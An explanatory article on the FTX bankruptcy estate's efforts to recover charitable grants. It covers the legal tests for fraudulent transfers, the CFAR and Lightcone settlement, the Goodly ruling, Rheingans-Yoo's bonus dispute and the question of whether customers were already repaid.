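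Rheingans-Yoo filed claims in the bankruptcy, and the court allowed the $650,000 for charity. His first choice was Manifold for Charity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-FTX Employee Fights to Give Bonus to Effective Altruist Group* (2025). The FTX Recovery Trust, which by then managed the estate, objected. He sat on Manifold's board, and the estate was already suing Manifold over earlier payments. He offered to send the money instead to 1Day Sooner, which promotes trials that deliberately infect volunteers to speed up vaccine research. The trust opposed this too, arguing that the court's order covered only the charity he had first named.

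Judge Owens ruled for Rheingans-Yoo on 20 January 2026, finding that the trust had no credible basis for its opposition, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-FTX Employee Can Give Bonus to Effective Altruism Group* (2026). Perera's *FTX Trust Fights To Claw Back $650K Charity Donation* (2025) reported that the trust had dismissed his request for sanctions as a litigation tactic. The trust faced sanctions after the ruling, according to Sullivan's *FTX Trust Hit With Sanctions After Ch. 11 Donation Fight Loss* (2026).

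FTX had not paid the charitable half of the bonus before it went bankrupt. The dispute concerned what the estate owed Rheingans-Yoo as a creditor, as Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee's Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026) makes clear. The two reports mentioned above misleadingly describe it as an attempt to claw back the bonus.

A charity could receive this money while others were returning theirs because it was pay rather than a gift. An employer that owes someone $650,000 for work reduces its debts by that amount when it pays, whether the cheque goes to the employee or to a charity the employee has chosen. Bankruptcy law counts paying an existing debt as value. An ordinary donation leaves a company with less money and the same debts. The word "discretionary" in Rheingans-Yoo's terms might have weakened his claim, but Bankman-Fried had set the amount before the collapse.

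The trust appealed. *FTX Trust To Appeal Loss On Ch. 11 Charity Claim Dispute* (Lever, 2026) lists the case as filed in Delaware's federal district court on 23 January 2026.

### Whether returning money creates a claim

Under section 502(h) of the Bankruptcy Code, a party that returns a transfer can get its own claim against the estate and share in the payments to creditors. *Section 502 and Claim Disallowance* says the party must have given consideration, meaning something in exchange, for the original transfer. Under section 502(d), a creditor that has received an avoidable transfer can't collect on its claims until it returns the money.

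A claim received for returning a grant was worth more at FTX than in most bankruptcies, because FTX's unsecured creditors recovered over 100% of their claims. If a charity returned $1 million and received an allowed claim for $1 million, it could expect to get the whole sum back eventually. The estate would have gone to court to recover money that it later had to pay back. In a bankruptcy that paid 10 cents on the dollar, the same claim would return $100,000.

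Recipients who paid for what they got have the best case. In *Mason v. Clark* (2015), a case in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Ohio, a woman had paid the debtor $35,000 for a half-interest in a property and later paid the trustee $30,000 to keep it. The court allowed her a claim for $30,000, the amount that undoing the transfer had cost her.

Recipients who return money to a bankruptcy estate and then file a claim for it face the objection that they gave the debtor nothing in exchange. In a case before the U.S. Bankruptcy Appellate Panel of the Ninth Circuit (2018), a company had sold wine barrels to a vineyard and received payment from another business, Walldesign. After Walldesign went bankrupt, the seller returned $5,928.66 and filed a claim for the same amount. The trustee objected that the seller had given Walldesign no consideration, since the barrels had gone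 to the vineyard. A charity that received a donation would have a weaker argument than the seller, because it had not sold anything to anyone.

Repaying the money does not guarantee an allowed claim against the bankruptcy estate. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Repaying an Avoided Transfer Doesn't Always Result in an Allowed Claim* describes an investor who sold his shares back to a company before it collapsed as a Ponzi scheme. A federal judge in Honolulu held that repaying the money would not turn the investor's disallowed claim into an allowed one.

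The charities that settled with FTX probably gave up any claim under section 502(h). GiveWell said it paid its $625,000 from unrestricted funds and did not mention a right to get any of it back. Effective Ventures expected its settlements to "permanently resolve matters" with the estate, which would be hard to reconcile with still having a claim for $26.8 million.

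## Why the estate claimed the grants, and how grantees answered

To recover a grant from a charity, the estate had to establish four things:

1. The money was a debtor's property.
2. The debtor was insolvent, or the people running it meant to defraud its creditors.
3. The debtor received less than reasonably equivalent value. The estate has to prove this only if it relies on insolvency.
4. The charity received the money or benefited from the payment, which makes it liable under section 550.

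Insolvency was probably the easiest part of the estate's case to prove. In a separate suit, the estate is trying to recover about $1.76 billion in cryptocurrency that Alameda allegedly paid in July 2021 to buy back FTX shares from Binance, a rival exchange. Owens let that claim proceed against Binance in the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Opinion and Order Regarding Defendants' Motions to Dismiss the Complaint*, dated 24 July 2026. The estate's evidence included an internal balance sheet from just before the deal, which put Alameda's net assets at about minus $2.7 billion. If that figure is right, Alameda was insolvent seven months before the Future Fund opened. The estate would need separate evidence of insolvency for a grant from another company, such as FTX US.

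The third step is also straightforward, because an ordinary grant is a gift.

### Why honest recipients can lose

Good faith alone does not protect a grantee that gave nothing in return for its grant. When the charity and the creditors are both innocent, the rule places the loss on the charity because the creditors had handed over money or coins.

One commenter made a similar point in a forum discussion with Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, one of the grantees the estate sued. The commenter wrote that the charity had at least got some use out of the donation, while the victims got nothing. This argument is less persuasive when a charity has already spent the grant and would have to cut its current work to repay it.

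Section 548(a)(2) of the Bankruptcy Code gives charities some protection. An estate can't use the insolvency-based claim to recover a charitable contribution of up to 15% of the debtor's gross income for the year, or a larger one that fits the debtor's usual pattern of giving. However, the exemption covers only contributions by a "natural person", meaning a human being, so a charity can't use it for a gift from Alameda or FTX Trading.

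The exemption depends on the debtor's income and giving, and the debtors here were companies, so it did not help grantees that the Future Fund's launch post named four individuals as donors. A grantee who could prove that Bankman-Fried was the real donor would do better to argue that the money was his, and that the grant therefore transferred no debtor's property. The estate would presumably reply that he had got the money from Alameda.

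Habryka thought extending the definition to corporations and foundations would have been a substantial improvement. The commenter doubted it would have helped in a case like FTX, because the exemption doesn't apply when the debtor actually intended to defraud its creditors. Charities that received money from the Madoff and Petters frauds had the same problem. Congress would also have to find a limit that suited both technology companies and supermarkets. A supermarket chain with thin margins could give away far more than its profits without exceeding 15% of its gross income.

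### Whose money was it?

The first step in the estate's argument is the most open to dispute. The estate told the court that the grant money came largely from customers' deposits and that it belonged to the companies. If customers still owned their deposits, it is hard to see how both claims could be true.

Take the earlier account, with $60 million of customers' money and $40 million of the company's, and suppose that it pays a $5 million grant. One traditional rule presumes that the account holder spends its own money first, since it had no right to spend anyone else's. Another divides the payment in proportion to the balance. The two rules give different answers until the company's share runs out:

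| Balance before the grant | Rule | Company money in the grant | Customer money in the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million customer, $40 million company | Own money first | $5 million | Nothing |
| $60 million customer, $40 million company | Proportional split | $2 million | $3 million |
| $60 million customer, no company money | Either | Nothing | $5 million |

The last row is probably closest to FTX in 2022, because the group had so little left to cover its customers' balances. So if customers owned their deposits, strong evidence that the group was spending customers' money would weaken the estate's claim to the grants.

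This difficulty does not arise if FTX's customers were only creditors, as a bank's depositors are. A bank owns the money people deposit and owes them the same amount. If FTX held its customers' money in the same way, the whole $5 million was company property in every row.

The other view has some legal support. In the Delaware bankruptcy court's order on Goodly Labs, Owens defined a debtor's property as what would have been in the estate if the debtor hadn't transferred it. That definition comes from *Begier v. IRS*, a 1990 Supreme Court case about an airline that had paid withheld taxes to the government before going bankrupt. The Court ruled that the airline had held the tax money in trust, so the payments were not transfers of its own property and its trustee couldn't recover them. A grantee could argue that FTX held deposits in trust too.

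Customers who claim to own money in a mixed account generally have to trace it, though, and Ray's investigators found that tracing mostly failed. A grantee who won the argument would also have shown only that the estate was the wrong party to sue, not that the grantee had a right to the money. That could still have helped the grantee a lot in practice, because thousands of customers would have struggled to organise a suit over their shares of one grant.

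In the Binance case, the estate alleged that Bankman-Fried had told Alameda to take about $1 billion of customer deposits for the share purchase. Owens ruled without deciding who owned the deposits or choosing a tracing rule.

Owens did hold that fraudulent-transfer claims exist to benefit creditors, and that the estate enforces creditors' rights when it brings them, so an arbitration clause that FTX had agreed to didn't bind the estate. The same reasoning helps explain how a company that committed fraud can recover its own gifts. She dismissed the estate's other claims, which concerned tweets by Binance and its founder, under the doctrine that courts won't settle disputes between wrongdoers. The defendants had not raised that doctrine against the fraudulent-transfer claims.

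A ruling on 12 August 2025 is even less help in establishing who owned ordinary deposits, because it concerned a lack of evidence about particular donations. Geoghegan (2025), in *Judge Denies Charitable Donation Claim In FTX Ch. 11*, reported that a judge had rejected a former customer's claim for nearly $700,000 because the customer had failed to prove what later happened to money donated to FTX's charity.

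### The Center for Applied Rationality and Lightcone

On 13 May 2024 the estate sued the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), two Lightcone companies and the FTX Foundation, according to PacerMonitor. CFAR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that teaches reasoning skills. Lightcone, which runs the discussion sites LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, was legally a project of CFAR when it received its FTX grants. One of the two Lightcone companies, Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc., was almost unused. Habryka said its most substantial activity had been receiving a $50 deposit from him.

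The complaint gave six payment dates in 2022:

- 3 March
- 8 July
- 13 July
- 18 August
- 20 September
- 3 October

Habryka said the timeline was roughly accurate, although he hadn't checked each date. The last payment came 39 days before the bankruptcy.

The total is less clear. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* reports a $2 million grant in March, 14 later wires totalling $2.9 million, and a $1 million deposit, which would add up to $5.9 million. Habryka put the grants at around $4 million and the deposit at $1 million. The two accounts roughly agree if the $4.9 million from the March grant and later wires already included the deposit.

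While Lightcone was buying the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley hotel, FTX had paid the deposit into escrow, where a neutral company holds money until a sale is complete. The estate called the deposit a loan that Lightcone had not repaid. Habryka replied that Lightcone had never owned the money and that the escrow company still held it. The sale closed on 4 November 2022, a week before FTX went bankrupt. The escrow company then tried to return the deposit to North Dimension but couldn't reach anyone there.

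If Habryka is right, Lightcone never controlled the $1 million and probably wasn't a transferee. The estate could still have argued that FTX paid the money for Lightcone's benefit, which section 550 also covers. But it would be odd to make Lightcone pay $1 million that the estate could apparently collect from the escrow company.

Habryka answered that Lightcone had spent or committed almost all of the grant money before FTX collapsed, mostly on its offices and two websites. He knew this was not a legal defence, since a recipient owes the value of the transfer whether or not it still has the cash, but it affected how much Lightcone could pay. He said Lightcone had offered about $700,000 of its roughly $900,000 in assets and cash reserves, and that the estate had refused without making a counter-offer.

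The estate also complained that CFAR had ignored its messages in 2023. Habryka admitted ignoring some of them while he spent months choosing a bankruptcy lawyer. He said every lawyer he interviewed had advised waiting, but he later thought this had been "kind of a mistake". He had also asked two of Lightcone's funders for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover existing liabilities.

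In July 2024 the non-profit asked the court to dismiss the suit, calling it "fatally flawed" (Lever, 2024, *Nonprofit Wants Out Of 'Fatally Flawed' $5M FTX Suit*). The two sides eventually settled for $1.7 million. Habryka wrote in a fundraising post, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), that Lightcone had given up around half of its Future Fund money and spent another 15% on legal fees. If the grants came to $4 million, the fees were about $600,000 and the dispute cost roughly $2.3 million in all, more than three times Lightcone's original offer.

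Lightcone did not have $1.7 million to spare for the settlement, so the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn and the parent organisation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund advanced it the money against future donations. Tallinn planned to pay only half of what the fund later recommended for Lightcone until the amount withheld reached $1.29 million. This meant that Lightcone was paying for much of the settlement with donations it would otherwise have received.

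### The Goodly ruling

The CFAR case settled, so the Goodly order is better evidence of how a court would treat these grants. Goodly received $500,000 on 8 March 2022 and $185,000 on 17 October 2022. The estate sued Goodly on 8 November 2024, and the FTX Recovery Trust later took over the case.

It is unclear who paid the first grant. The complaint named the Foundation as the transferor, but the trust later argued that the money had come directly from a debtor's bank account. Owens noted that the complaint described the source only as a "Prime Trust – FTX account", without saying who held it. According to another paragraph of the complaint, both sums went from debtors' accounts to the Foundation and then to Goodly. The Foundation is therefore the most likely payer of both grants, using money it had received from the companies the same day. Owens did not mention the Future Fund. The first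 payment came shortly after the Fund's launch, during its open call, but the timing doesn't show that the Fund chose Goodly.

Goodly mainly argued that the Foundation was not bankrupt, so its gifts were not transfers of a debtor's property. It relied on an appeals court decision that fraudulent-transfer law doesn't cover transfers by a non-debtor. Owens found that case different because the plaintiff had not alleged facts showing that debtors' assets had been transferred. In Goodly's case, the trust alleged that the same insiders controlled the companies and the Foundation, that the companies provided most of the Foundation's money, and that the Foundation stopped operating when the companies collapsed.

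Owens also accepted that these facts could make the Foundation the companies' alter ego, meaning a court could disregard the legal separation between them. Goodly reserved the right to dispute whether the trust could use that doctrine to reach someone else's property, and Owens assumed for her ruling that it could. She mentioned no argument from Goodly that the money had belonged to FTX's customers.

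Owens then considered whether the insiders had intended to defraud creditors. The trust argued that donations made Bankman-Fried look generous while he was committing fraud. Owens inferred that a good reputation would have helped to hide the fraud and encouraged outsiders to invest, which would have supported Bankman-Fried's plan to cover the shortfall in the accounts by growing the business. In 2024 the same court had rejected an intent claim over an FTX corporate acquisition because the complaint didn't explain how the purchase advanced the fraud.

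This reasoning could apply to nearly any grant from the Foundation, because it concerns the donations' combined effect. It seems weaker for a $185,000 payment that few people outside Goodly would have noticed. It could also help Goodly, which might say that if the gifts bought the FTX group a useful reputation, the companies got something for their money. The trust's best answer is probably that a reputation which prolonged the fraud was worth nothing to creditors.

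Owens let all five fraudulent-transfer counts continue: actual and constructive fraud under federal law, the same two under Delaware law, and the claim for recovery. At this stage she had to treat the trust's factual allegations as true, so Goodly could still rebut them with evidence.

She dismissed the sixth count, unjust enrichment, because the trust had alleged nothing to suggest that Goodly knew of the fraud or did anything wrong. That claim requires that the recipient had no justification for keeping the benefit. Goodly's apparent innocence made no difference to the other five counts. The trust had 30 days to ask for permission to amend the dismissed count.

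### Requests for records and the filing deadline

The estate usually approached grantees before suing them, and some did not cooperate. On 25 October 2023 it asked the court to help it get records from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that had received $6.5 million between May and September 2022. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023) quotes the estate as saying that the Center had refused to account for the money voluntarily. A phone call in August and emails in early October had not resolved the dispute, and the Center had not answered a formal request made on 10 October. In this filing, the estate sought documents, not repayment.

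Most recoveries did not involve a lawsuit. In a forum post about the FTX court examiner's 2024 report, Molly quoted its finding that the FTX group had made more than 1,200 charitable donations. The estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without suing. Its lawyers had started with the largest donations and decided that the smallest were not worth the cost of pursuing, although many people with grants under $50,000 had received letters asking for the money back.

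The estate had two years from the bankruptcy filings to bring its claims, so the deadline fell in November 2024. White, who writes a newsletter about cryptocurrency, counted more than thirty suits filed within a few days that month, several against political committees and non-profits. The Goodly suit came three days before the second anniversary of the first bankruptcy filings.

A grantee that the estate had not sued by then was generally safe, unless it had signed an agreement to pause the deadline. A letter demanding repayment did not pause the deadline. Grantees abroad could be a little less sure they were safe, because the estate might have been able to use foreign laws with longer time limits.

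### The objection that customers were being repaid

By 2024 the estate expected to have up to $16.3 billion to distribute, while FTX owed about $11 billion to customers and other non-governmental creditors. Most customers could expect about 118% of their account balances. The court approved the repayment plan that October, a month before the estate sued Goodly. A charity could reasonably ask why it should give up money for people who were already due to receive more than FTX had owed them.

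The answer depends partly on what a customer had lost. Blockworks reported that the plan valued cryptocurrency at its November 2022 prices. If a customer held a coin worth $20,000 at the time of the bankruptcy and $60,000 when the estate paid out, a 118% payment would be $23,600, or about 39% of the cost of replacing the coin.

Courts also judge solvency at the time of the payment. Much of the surplus came from the later rise in cryptocurrency prices, so it wasn't available to pay customers in 2022. The plan's success therefore doesn't show that the companies could afford their grants when they made them.

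The objection is much stronger for customers who had held dollars, because they were due to get all of their money back, plus something extra for the delay. It probably gives a grantee no defence, but it makes it harder to argue that a charity had to return its grant for those customers to be repaid in full.
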